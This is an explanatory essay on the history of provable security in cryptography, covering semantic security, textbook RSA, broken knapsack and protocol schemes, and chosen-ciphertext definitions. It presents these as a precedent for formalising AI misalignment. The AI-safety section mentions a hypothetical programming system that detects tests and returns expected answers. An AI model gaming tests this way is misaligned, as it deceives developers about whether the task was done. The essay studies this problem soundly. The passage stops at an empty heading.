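# Provable security in cryptography as a precedent for a formal theory of AI misalignment

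## How encryption was judged before 1982, and the question this raises for AI

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret, and for checking who sent it and whether anyone has changed it on the way. For most of its history, people considered a cipher good if nobody had yet broken it. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have increasingly used an approach called provable security. They define mathematically what a scheme must achieve against an attacker with stated powers, then prove that a particular scheme meets the definition, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) estimated that about half of all work in the field took this approach. He suspects that definitions could change the character of other fields too, and some AI safety researchers hope that theirs is one of them.

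An encryption scheme turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that should mean nothing to an eavesdropper. The ciphertext depends on a key, which is a number or string of symbols, and the receiver needs the right key to recover the plaintext. Cryptographers ordinarily assume that the eavesdropper knows the algorithm and lacks only the secret key. Until the 1970s, sender and receiver had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, which in practice meant sending it by courier or registered mail. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed public-key encryption, in which each user has two keys. Anyone can look up a user's public key in a directory and use it to encrypt messages to that user, who decrypts them with a second, secret key. Computing the secret key from the public one must be infeasible. Users no longer need a courier,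 but an attacker can now use the directory to encrypt messages of their own choosing.

Diffie and Hellman observed that, until the twentieth century, codebreakers had eventually broken every proposed cipher. Rogaway describes how somebody would devise a scheme, wait to see whether interesting attacks emerged, revise the scheme if they did, and wait again. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, call this an "endless cycle". The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, earned its reputation this way, after IBM had spent seventeen man-years trying and failing to break it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman accepted the same test for their own scheme, RSA, when they introduced it in the 1978 paper *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. They wrote that nobody knew how to prove a scheme secure, so one could only "see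 whether anyone can think of a way to break it".

When a search for attacks on an encryption scheme fails, the result depends on which attacks the searchers thought to try. The search also doesn't define what counts as a break, which turned out to be the more serious gap. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, places the change to provable security in 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition of secrecy and a scheme they could prove met it. He adds in a footnote that this greatly simplifies the history.

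### Perfect secrecy and its price

One much earlier result did not depend on anybody's failure to find an attack. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how a cipher would fare against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some idea of how probable each message is. Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if the sight of the ciphertext leaves all these probabilities exactly where they were. In symbols, for every message M and every ciphertext C,

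P(M | C) = P(M),

whatever the probabilities of the messages were to begin with. By Bayes' theorem this is equivalent to P(C | M) = P(C), which means that every message is equally likely to produce any given ciphertext.

The one-time pad meets this condition. The sender writes the message as a string of n bits, chooses a key of n random bits, and adds the two strings bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The receiver adds the same key again to recover the message. For any message and ciphertext of n bits, exactly one key, their bitwise sum, turns the message into the ciphertext. The sender chooses that key with probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the message is, so the ciphertext carries no information about which message the sender encrypted. Shannon's smallest example has two messages and two equally likely keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse, so an eavesdropper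 who sees a 0 learns nothing about which message it stands for.

Shannon proved that every cipher with perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. Any one key must send different messages to different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt, so it produces as many ciphertexts as there are messages. Under perfect secrecy, each of these ciphertexts must be reachable from every message. A single message needs a different key to reach each one, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2ⁿ messages of n bits, so the key must have at least n bits. The key can also be used only once, as Blömer (2006) points out in *Randomness and Secrecy*. If a sender uses it for two messages, an eavesdropper can add the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two plaintexts. Two parties who can safely exchange that much key could often have exchanged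 the messages by the same route. Diffie and Hellman judged the system impractical for most purposes.

### Efficient attackers and negligible chances

Practical ciphers have short keys, so an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key. Their security therefore depends on how much computation an attack takes. Cryptographers assign a scheme a number n, called the security parameter, which is often the length of the key, and ask how the attacker's effort grows as n grows.

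An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 128, n³ is about two million, and doubling n multiplies it by eight. Trying every key of n bits takes up to 2ⁿ steps. For n = 128, that is a 39-digit number, and doubling n squares it. A modest increase in key length therefore adds little work for honest users but makes trying every key infeasible. Katz and Lindell describe an efficient strategy as one that somebody can carry out in a lifetime.

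An attacker can also be lucky, so a sensible definition has to allow some chance of success. Cryptographers call a probability negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and 1 over every other fixed power of n. The chance of guessing an n-bit key at the first attempt, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible, while a chance of 1/n¹⁰ is not. If each attempt has a negligible chance of success, an attacker who makes a polynomial number of attempts still has only a negligible chance overall. Polynomial time and negligible probability both describe what happens as n grows, so they alone don't determine whether a key of a particular length is long enough.

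### What textbook RSA gives away

RSA was the first public-key scheme to become widely known, and its plain form shows how much can go wrong when nobody has defined what counts as a break. The owner of the keys chooses two large primes p and q and publishes their product N with an exponent e. To encrypt a message, represented as a number m smaller than N, the sender raises m to the power e and divides by N. The remainder is the ciphertext. The owner decrypts it by repeating the calculation on the ciphertext with a secret exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can factor N can compute d and decrypt the messages.

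Rivest and colleagues therefore judged the security of their scheme, RSA, by how long the best factoring method they knew would take. At one operation per microsecond, that method would take 3.9 hours to factor a 50-digit N and 3.8 billion years to factor a 200-digit one. A German team factored a 200-digit number of this kind in 2005, using better algorithms. Rivest and colleagues could not prove that every way of breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, and they invited readers to try to break it.

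Small numbers make the scheme easy to work through by hand. Let p = 7, q = 11 and e = 7, so that N = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. Then d = 43, because 7 × 43 = 301 = 5 × 60 + 1. Suppose two correspondents have agreed to write 2 for "yes" and 3 for "no".

| Message | Raised to the power 7 | Remainder on division by 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ("yes") | 128 | 51 |
| 3 ("no") | 2,187 | 31 |

An eavesdropper intercepts the number 51. She knows N and e, which are public, and she knows that the message is either yes or no. She encrypts 2 and gets 51, so she has read the message without factoring 77 or finding the secret exponent. Replacing 77 with a number hundreds of digits long would not help, since she would still need only two ordinary encryptions.

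Rivest and colleagues had mentioned the idea behind this attack. They noted that publishing an encryption procedure always reveals one slow way to decrypt, which is to encrypt every possible message until one matches the ciphertext. They dismissed it because there would be so many messages to test. Their reasoning holds for messages drawn at random from all the numbers below N, but people often send messages from a short list. Blömer shows that the attack works against any public-key scheme in which the same plaintext always yields the same ciphertext. Sound versions of RSA mix random padding into the message before encrypting it, and cryptographers call the version without padding "textbook" RSA. A single random bit of key completely hides a yes or no in Shannon's table, whereas textbook RSA does not hide it with a key of any length.

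Textbook RSA also leaks information about the plaintext when the eavesdropper has no list of guesses. A number is a square modulo a prime p if it is the remainder of some square on division by p. A number's Jacobi symbol modulo N is the product of two signs, one for p and one for q. The sign for p is +1 if the number is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not, and the sign for q is defined in the same way. (Numbers that share a factor with N have symbol 0.) As Goldwasser and Micali (1982) stress in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, the symbol can be computed efficiently from N alone, without knowing p and q. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, so the symbol of mᵉ is the symbol of m multiplied by itself e times. In RSA e is always odd, and an odd power of +1 or −1 has the same sign. Every ciphertext therefore has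 the same Jacobi symbol as its plaintext, and anyone can compute it. In the example above, 2 and 3 both have symbol −1, so the symbol would not distinguish them. It would have done so if the correspondents had chosen 4 for "no", because 4 and its ciphertext 60 both have symbol +1.

RSA may still be hard to invert, because inverting it means recovering the whole of a randomly chosen m. Goldwasser and Micali compared encryption of this kind to covering one's face with a handkerchief. The wearer's mother will still recognise the wearer, and strangers can still see height and hair colour. A small leak can matter a good deal. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gives the example of a card game played over the telephone, which is worthless if a player can work out the colour of a hidden card. Richard Lipton had found that a scheme designed for this purpose by the inventors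 of RSA leaked one bit per card.

### Two schemes that people trusted

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key scheme that encrypts a message as a sum. The public key is a list of numbers, one for each bit of the message. To encrypt, the sender adds up the numbers whose corresponding bits are 1. Finding which numbers on the list add up to a given total is the knapsack problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

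The owner of the key can avoid this difficulty because she built the list from an easy one. Her secret list might be 2, 3, 7, 15, in which each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, so totals are easy to split. A total of 24 must include 15, since the others come to only 12. That leaves 9, which must include 7, and then 2. To disguise the list, the owner multiplies each entry by 10 and keeps the remainder on division by 31, which gives 20, 30, 8, 26. The message 1011 encrypts to 20 + 8 + 26 = 54. To decrypt it, the owner multiplies 54 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and again takes the remainder on division by 31. The result is 24, the total split above.

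Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the scheme. In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, Shamir showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor was as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. In 1982 Shamir broke the basic version and collected the money. His method takes the public list and finds a multiplier and a divisor that turn it back into an easy list. Any pair that does this will decrypt messages, even if it isn't the owner's. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeats the disguise, and Ernie Brickell claimed it in 1984 by breaking a system with forty repetitions in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The general knapsack problem may be as hard as everyone believed, but the disguise produced only special cases of it, which were easy to solve.

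The other case, also published in 1978, is Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder's protocol, a fixed exchange of messages by which two people on a network could use public-key encryption to confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob returns her number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted for him. Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each concludes that the other is really there.

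In 1995, Gavin Lowe published a flaw in the protocol, which had been in print for seventeen years. Suppose Alice uses it to open an exchange with Mallory, a registered but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob, and passes it on. Bob believes Alice has written to him and sends a reply encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read this reply, but forwards it to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's answer, decrypts it, and sends the number it contains back encrypted for Mallory, who can now finish the exchange with Bob in Alice's name. Mallory never breaks the encryption. The attack fails if Bob includes his name in his reply, because Alice then sees that the answer came from someone other than Mallory.

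A scheme's survival is still some evidence that it is secure. RSA began with much the same evidence for its security as the knapsack scheme, and nobody has published an efficient way to invert it on an ordinary computer. But a reader in 1978 had little basis for predicting which of the two would last.

### The question for AI safety

Developers of AI systems are in a somewhat similar position. They look for misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend, largely by testing. They try prompts and scenarios, correct the bad behaviour they find, and test again. A list of known failures is an uncertain guide because of optimisation pressure, the strength of a search for outcomes that score well on some measure. If a developer rewards a programming system for passing a set of tests, a weak search will mostly find genuine attempts at the program, while a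 stronger one will also find programs that detect the tests and return the expected answers, since these score just as well. A harder search tends to expose more gaps between the measure and what the developer meant, including gaps that nobody had thought to list.

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals, optimisation and related notions. Some of its researchers think cryptography got beyond its list of failures by finding the right definitions, and they want the same for AI. The history above also allows a narrower reading. Goldwasser and Micali defined what it means to keep a message secret, but Needham and Schroeder needed a definition of what it means to confirm an identity, which even a perfect definition of secrecy would not have provided. Should AI safety seek one formal theory of agents from which the particular dangers can be derived, or should it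 formalise the dangers one at a time?

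## Semantic security: defining what an eavesdropper must not learn

Goldwasser and Micali formalised one danger, that an eavesdropper learns something about an encrypted message. They presented the work in 1982, while they were graduate students. Goldreich (2019), in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, recalls that other researchers did not understand it for a couple of years. Goldwasser and Micali worked from definition to scheme to proof, an order that later became standard.

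Defining secrecy directly tends to produce a list of things the eavesdropper must not learn: the message, its first word, whether it mentions money, whether it repeats yesterday's message. Somebody can always add another item. According to Goldreich, earlier attempts to define security got no further than such lists. Goldwasser and Micali avoided the need for a list by comparing what an eavesdropper can work out about a message before and after seeing the ciphertext.

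### With and without the ciphertext

A scheme has semantic security if, for every efficient algorithm that computes something about a message from its ciphertext, another efficient algorithm can compute the same thing almost as well without the ciphertext. The 1984 paper expresses this through guessing games. A message M is drawn at random from a distribution the adversary knows, and the adversary must guess f(M), where f is any function of the message, such as its first letter or the whole message. Without the ciphertext, the adversary's best strategy is to guess the most probable value. If 70% of replies to a question are "yes", it guesses "yes" and is right 70% of the time. In the version that is harder for the scheme to pass, the adversary sees the public key, chooses f, and receives an encryption of M. The scheme passes if no efficient adversary does more than negligibly better with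 the ciphertext than without it. Textbook RSA fails because an eavesdropper can encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key, see which result matches the ciphertext, and guess correctly every time.

Cryptographers now usually state the definition in terms of simulation, an idea that also underlies several later definitions, as Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, explains. For every efficient algorithm A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every distribution of messages M and all functions f and h,

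Pr[A(pk, E(M), |M|, h(M)) = f(M)] < Pr[A′(|M|, h(M)) = f(M)] + a negligible amount.

This formula adds the public key pk to the one *How To Simulate It* (Pan, 2021) gives for shared-key encryption. E(M) is the ciphertext and |M| is the length of the message. The function h represents what the adversary already knows about the message, and f represents what it wants to find out. Only A sees the ciphertext.

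A′ is called the simulator, and it can be simple. It generates its own key pair, encrypts a meaningless message of the right length, gives the result to A together with h(M), and repeats A's answer. If A did noticeably worse on the meaningless message than on the real one, then A could tell their ciphertexts apart, which a secure scheme rules out. The length appears on both sides of the formula because semantic security does not hide it, as *Foundation of Cryptography* (Applebaum and Haitner, 2017) notes. Under any such scheme, a sender who answers "yes" or "no" reveals the answer, because the two words differ in length.

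Goldwasser and Micali called this a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited computing power. The limit is essential because, as Reyzin stresses in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, the ciphertext and the public key in public-key encryption together contain enough information to determine the message. The adversary just does not have enough time to extract it.

The definition applies to every efficient A, including algorithms that nobody has written yet, and to every f, so it needs no list of attacks or secrets. Goldwasser and Micali even allowed functions that no computer could calculate. The definition also needs no model of what the adversary wants, because the same inequality limits what any efficient adversary can compute from the ciphertext, whatever its goal. It does fix how long the adversary may run and what it gets to see. Goldreich thinks cryptography needs this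 generality because an attacker is likely to do what the designer dismissed or ignored. Researchers who want to take AI safety beyond lists of known failures would need a similarly general definition.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is awkward to prove directly, because a proof has to cover every function f and every message distribution, and construct a simulator. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave a second definition, which cryptographers now state as a security game between an adversary and an honest party called the challenger.

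1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key for security parameter n, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose a bit b, encrypts m_b, and gives the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary computes for as long as its limits allow, then outputs 0 or 1 as its guess at b. It wins if the guess is right.

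The adversary's advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 1] − Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 0],

which equals 2 × Pr[A wins] − 1. An adversary that tosses a coin has advantage 0, and so does one that always answers 1. An adversary that wins 75% of the time has advantage 0.5, and one that always wins has advantage 1. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. Cryptographers call this property indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA, because an adversary with the public key can encrypt any plaintexts it likes. As the blog post *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) points out, f, the distribution and the simulator have all disappeared, and the adversary's target has become a plain one-half.

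In the original version, one algorithm looks for the two messages and another tries to tell their encryptions apart. A scheme can meet this definition even if some pairs can be told apart, provided that no efficient algorithm can find them. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, notes that for the public-key schemes known at the time, encrypting the secret key could conceivably reveal it. The adversary cannot exploit this in the game, since it does not know the key and so cannot submit it as a message. The definition therefore gives no assurance about a protocol that sends the owner's secret key in encrypted form.

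### Three definitions that coincide

An encryption scheme that prevents an eavesdropper from telling two encrypted messages apart also prevents them from learning arbitrary facts about a message, and the reverse is also true, although telling two messages apart seems a much smaller achievement.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart, and consider a sender who sends m₀ half the time and m₁ the other half. Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess correctly which message was sent more than 50% of the time. The adversary can do better by using the ciphertext, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

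For the other direction, suppose an algorithm A guesses f(M) from the ciphertext with probability p + ε, where p is the best achievable probability without the ciphertext. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, turn A into a player of the indistinguishability game. The player draws m₀ and m₁ independently from the same distribution, submits them, and runs A on the ciphertext it receives. If A's answer equals f of exactly one of the two messages, the player names that message. Otherwise it tosses a coin. A's answer is right for the encrypted message with probability at least p + ε, and for the other message with probability at most p, since A's input does not depend on that other message. The player therefore wins with probability at least ½ + ε/2. For example, if the best blind guess succeeds 50% of the time and A succeeds 60% of the time, the player wins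 at least 55% of its games. To keep the proof short, Dodis and Ruhl considered only functions f for which a proposed value can be checked efficiently. The original proof covered every function, but its player had an edge of only about ε².

Andrew Yao proposed a third definition in 1982, based on counting bits. Alice has a long series of messages, and Bob has an encryption of each but no secret key. Alice wants to send Bob as few bits as possible while still letting him recover all the messages efficiently. The encryption scheme is secure if she must send as many bits as she would if Bob had no ciphertexts.

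A proof that Sloan credits to Charles Rackoff shows that a scheme that fails the indistinguishability game also fails Yao's test. Suppose a scheme fails the game because some program can guess an encrypted bit correctly 60% of the time. Each message is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so without the ciphertexts Alice must send one bit per message. If the messages are 1, 0, 0, 1, Alice tells Bob only whether each neighbouring pair differs, which takes three bits instead of four. Bob now knows that the series is either 1001 or 0110. He runs the program on all the ciphertexts and picks the series that agrees with more of its guesses. He will often be wrong with four messages but almost always right with thousands. The ciphertexts have saved Alice a bit, so the scheme fails Yao's test.

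In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) proved that all three definitions are equivalent. They took this as evidence that "the right formalization of the notion of security has been reached". The definitions came from different starting points, so their equivalence suggests that they don't just reflect one author's taste.

Sloan found, however, that the original definitions were not equivalent. Goldwasser and Micali had allowed the program that generates keys to know the distribution of messages in advance, and Sloan used this to build a counterexample. When all n-bit messages are equally likely, his system sends 000…0 and 111…1 unencrypted and encrypts everything else properly. An adversary in the indistinguishability game can submit those two messages and always win. But a sender picks one of them with probability only 2/2ⁿ, so on average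 the ciphertext barely helps an eavesdropper guess anything about a message. The system therefore satisfies both semantic security and Yao's definition. Sloan removed the discrepancy by requiring the key generator to work without knowing the distribution. The system must then be secure for every distribution, including one with only the two weak messages.

The argument from agreement is somewhat weaker than it first appears, because the agreement is partly the result of a choice. Sloan gave the equivalence as his theoretical reason for preferring his version of the definitions. He also had a practical reason: designers already tried to protect messages of every kind, and Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme did so. All three definitions also assume an eavesdropper who only listens, so their agreement could not show whether users need protection from an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted.

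### Why encryption must be randomised

An adversary can use the trial encryptions that defeat textbook RSA to win the game against any other public-key scheme that encrypts without randomness. It encrypts m₀ and checks whether the result matches the ciphertext it was given, which gives it an advantage of 1 however hard the scheme is to invert.

Deterministic encryption always reveals something about the message, even if the sender avoids messages from a short list of likely ones. At a minimum, the ciphertext reveals whether the encryption of the message ends in a 0. Sloan concedes that this is not an interesting fact, but it is still a fact about the message.

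A secure scheme therefore uses fresh random numbers each time it encrypts, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts. A hundred equally likely ciphertexts per message would be too few, because the adversary could encrypt m₀ a few hundred times and would probably produce the ciphertext it was given if that was an encryption of m₀. The chance of a match has to be negligible.

Randomness alone is not enough either, because a function can hide a number as a whole and still reveal one bit of it. Suppose Bob sends a one-bit message by picking a large random number x whose last bit is the message, then encoding x with a function that is hard to invert. Goldwasser and Micali show how this can fail. One such function raises a fixed number g to the power x and takes the remainder on division by a large prime p. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x on an ordinary computer, but its last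 bit is easy to find, because for a suitable g the result is a square modulo p exactly when x is even. With g = 2 and p = 11, for example, the even powers leave remainders 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are all the squares modulo 11.

### A scheme that meets the definition

Goldwasser and Micali needed a yes-or-no question that anyone could pose but only the owner of the secret key could answer. They chose whether a number is a square modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes p and q. Anyone can compute the number's Jacobi symbol, the product of its Legendre symbols for p and q, without knowing the primes. If the Jacobi symbol is +1, the Legendre symbols are either both +1, and the number is a square modulo N, or both −1, and it is not. These two cases are equally common, and the Jacobi symbol does not show which one holds.

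The quadratic residuosity problem is to decide whether a number with symbol +1 is a square modulo N. It is easy for anyone who knows p and q. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it without them, although Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. Goldwasser and Micali's hardness assumption is that no such way exists.

The public key consists of N and one non-square y with symbol +1. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N and sends the remainder after dividing r² by N. To encrypt a 1, she sends the remainder after dividing yr² by N. She encrypts a longer message one bit at a time, with a new r for each bit.

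Take N = 77 = 7 × 11 and y = 6. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Since 6 is in neither list, both of its signs are −1, so its symbol is +1.

| Random r | Encryption of 0: r² modulo 77 | Encryption of 1: 6r² modulo 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 73 |
| 10 | 23 | 61 |

To decrypt 73, the owner divides it by 7 and gets a remainder of 3. This is not a square modulo 7, so the bit was a 1. Dividing 25 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square, so that bit was a 0. When the prime p is too large for her to list the squares, she can raise the ciphertext to the power (p − 1)/2 and check whether the remainder on division by p is 1.

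With N = 77, each bit has only 15 possible ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper could list them all. With a 2,048-bit N, there are far too many to list, but each bit of the message encrypts to 2,048 bits, so a kilobyte of text becomes two megabytes.

### Turning a distinguisher into a solver

The scheme's security proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient program D wins the indistinguishability game against the scheme with advantage ε. Goldwasser and Micali show how to build a second program, the solver, that uses D to decide whether a given number x with symbol +1 is a square modulo N.

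The solver must give D a public key, but it has only N and no non-square y. It therefore picks a random number with symbol +1, which will be a non-square half the time, and tries D on ciphertexts made with this number. If the number were a square, the encryptions of 0 and of 1 would both be random squares, and D could not tell any two messages apart. So if D does tell them apart, the number must be a non-square, and if D fails, the solver picks another. Goldwasser and Micali used a search of this kind to prove that publishing y does not make the residuosity problem easier.

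Next, the solver looks for a single bit that D is sensitive to. Suppose D chooses the messages 000 and 110. The solver changes the first into the second one bit at a time, encrypts each message along the way many times, and records how often D answers 1.

| Message | How often D answers 1 |
|---|---|
| 000 | 30% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 110 | 60% |

D's advantage here is 0.3, and most of it comes from the second step, where only the middle bit changes. In general, if the two messages differ in ℓ places, at least one of the ℓ steps contributes at least ε/ℓ.

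The solver puts x where that bit would go. Say x is 17. The solver encrypts a 1 for the first place, perhaps as 73, and a 0 for the third, perhaps as 25, and gives D the ciphertext (73, 17, 25). This ciphertext encrypts 100 if 17 is a square modulo 77, and 110 if it is not. D's answer therefore gives the solver some information about whether x is a square.

A single output from D is weak evidence, and D's percentages are averages over many ciphertexts, so it might do badly on 17 in particular. Before each run, the solver therefore multiplies x by the square of a new random number. For example, multiplying 17 by 4, 9 and 16 gives 68, 76 and 41 modulo 77. The products are random squares if x is a square, and random non-squares with symbol +1 otherwise. The solver also encrypts the other two bits afresh each time. Over many runs, D will output 1 about 36% of the time if x is a square and about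 60% if it is not. For x = 17, the frequency would settle near 60%, because 17 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and is therefore not a square. The method also works for much smaller gaps. If the two frequencies were 49% and 51%, 250,000 runs would be enough to identify the right one with 99% probability.

If D is efficient and its advantage is not negligible, the solver efficiently decides quadratic residuosity, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can. So no such D exists. The solver does not depend on how D works. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes a reduction as a "wrapper" around the attacker's program. The same wrapper works for every program that wins the game, so a finite proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented.

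Multiplying by random squares also rules out the kind of weakness that broke the knapsack scheme, where a problem that was hard in general had easy special cases. For any given N, a program that does noticeably better than chance on average can be converted into one that works reliably for every x. The sender therefore doesn't risk picking a ciphertext from an easy subset, but the key owner still has to choose an N that is hard to factor.

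Bellare considers the term "provable security" somewhat misleading and sometimes says "reductionist security" instead. The proof transfers confidence from a problem mathematicians have long studied to a new scheme, but it does not establish that the problem is hard.

### From growth rates to numbers

The theorem above is asymptotic, meaning that it describes security as the security parameter grows, so the reduction may be of little use to someone choosing a specific key length.

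Suppose D has an advantage of 1/1,000 on messages a million bits long. The 1984 proof then yields a program that correctly decides whether a number is a square with probability at least ½ + ε/5ℓ, or 0.5 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ here. Raising that to 99% would take about 6 × 10²⁰ runs of D, or some twenty million years at a million runs per second. The solver still counts as efficient because its running time is polynomial in n. But if somebody could factor N in less than twenty million years, D could exist without contradicting anything believed about N. The loss may come from the proof rather than the scheme, but a user who relies on the proof must still allow for it, usually by choosing a longer and slower key.

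In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway developed an alternative called concrete security, which states an adversary's advantage as an explicit function of its resources. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, applied it to encryption with a shared key. Here the adversary cannot encrypt messages for itself, so the game does it instead. The adversary submits pairs of messages and receives an encryption of one from each pair, always the left one or always the right one, and it has to work out which. Security is then the function

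Adv(t, q, μ) = the greatest advantage of any adversary that runs for time t and submits q pairs totalling μ bits.

Treating t and q separately is useful in practice because an attacker can buy computing time more easily than persuade the key's owner to encrypt messages.

This approach also reveals differences that the asymptotic one hides. A block cipher, such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), scrambles blocks of a fixed size, and there are several ways to encrypt longer messages with it. In cipher block chaining, the sender combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before scrambling it. In counter mode, she scrambles the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds the results to the message as if they were a one-time pad. Bellare and colleagues found that, if the scrambling function were perfectly random, an adversary would have no advantage against counter mode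 but a small one against cipher block chaining, which grows roughly as the square of the amount of text encrypted. They also showed that definitions that are asymptotically equivalent can differ in strength, because some of the reductions between them unavoidably lose advantage.

Block ciphers had long seemed to lie outside provable security. DES, for example, has a key of exactly 56 bits and no parameter that can grow. An adversary can always break it by trying every key, which takes a fixed number of steps and so counts as efficient in the asymptotic sense. Rogaway (2016) recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that he and Bellare at first thought this made a proof impossible, but then saw that a reduction needs only a numerical measure of how well each adversary does.

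With Joe Kilian, they applied this idea to a widely used way of computing an authentication code, a short tag by which the recipient can check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Suppose an adversary sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, made with a cipher whose blocks are l bits long. According to the bound that Bellare reports, its chance of forging a new tag is at most

ε + (3q²m² + 1)/2ˡ,

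where ε measures how well an adversary with similar resources can tell the cipher from a random function. Rogaway works out an example with a similar formula and the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES, which has 128-bit blocks. After a billion messages of one kilobyte each, the extra chance of forgery is at most 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. DES has 64-bit blocks, and for the same billion messages the second term of Bellare's bound comes to about 3,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem then guarantees nothing. This is not just a shortcoming of the proof, because Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found an attack that works after about 2ˡᐟ² messages, or roughly four billion for DES.

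Concrete security never defines when a scheme is secure. Rogaway regards such a definition as often unnecessary and even artificial, since a scheme's users have to decide how much risk to accept.

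## Chosen-ciphertext security: defining security against active attackers

Semantic security deals with an attacker who only listens. Someone who controls part of a network can also change messages on the way, and Goldwasser and Micali's scheme makes this easy. Multiplying any ciphertext by the published non-square y flips the hidden bit. It turns r², which encrypts a 0, into yr², which encrypts a 1, and it turns yr² into (yr)², which is a square and so encrypts a 0. In the earlier example with N = 77 and y = 6, 25 encrypts a 0. Multiplying 25 by 6 gives 150, which leaves a remainder of 73 when divided by 77, and 73 encrypts a 1.

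Suppose voters send 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An attacker who intercepts an encrypted ballot can reverse the vote, without learning what it was, by multiplying the ballot by 6 before passing it on. The security proof is still correct, because it limits only what an attacker can learn from a ciphertext. Cryptographers call a scheme malleable if an attacker can turn one ciphertext into another whose plaintext has a known relation to the first.

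Malleability also helps an attacker read messages if the key's owner will decrypt other ciphertexts for them. To read 73, the attacker multiplies it by a square, such as 4, and gets 61. The result looks unrelated to 73 but hides the same bit, so when the owner decrypts it to 1, the attacker learns that 73 also hides a 1.

### A game with decryption

The indistinguishability game can include this kind of help by letting the adversary ask the challenger to decrypt ciphertexts, both before it submits its two messages and after it receives the challenge, which is the encryption of one of them. The challenger returns each plaintext, or the symbol ⊥ if the ciphertext is invalid. Later requests can depend on the challenge, but the adversary cannot ask for the challenge itself to be decrypted.

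Moni Naor and Moti Yung's 1990 definition lets the adversary request decryptions only before the challenge. It describes an attacker who has access to the owner's computer over lunch but loses it before the interesting message arrives. Cryptographers call this property IND-CCA1. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon also allowed requests after the challenge. This stronger property is IND-CCA2, and it is what "chosen-ciphertext security" now usually means. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails it because the adversary can multiply the challenge by 4 and ask for the decryption.

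The ban on submitting the challenge looks artificial, since an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted should be able to submit that one too. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) raise this objection in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*. They reply that protocols for agreeing on a session key, a temporary key for one conversation, effectively create a situation where the attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted but not the challenge. They also advise against reading the game too literally, since its purpose is to identify schemes that designers can safely build into larger protocols. Rogaway defends a definition for block ciphers that is similarly generous to the attacker, arguing that simple, pessimistic definitions serve basic components better than complicated, more faithful ones.

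The exact rules of the game still took time to settle. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) reports that Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found in 2009 that the supposedly standard definition existed in several versions, which did not quite agree on when and how the game should forbid decryption of the challenge. *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Phan and Pointcheval, 2004) counts decryption requests before and after the challenge separately and shows that no number of requests at one stage can replace a request at the other.

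### Non-malleability

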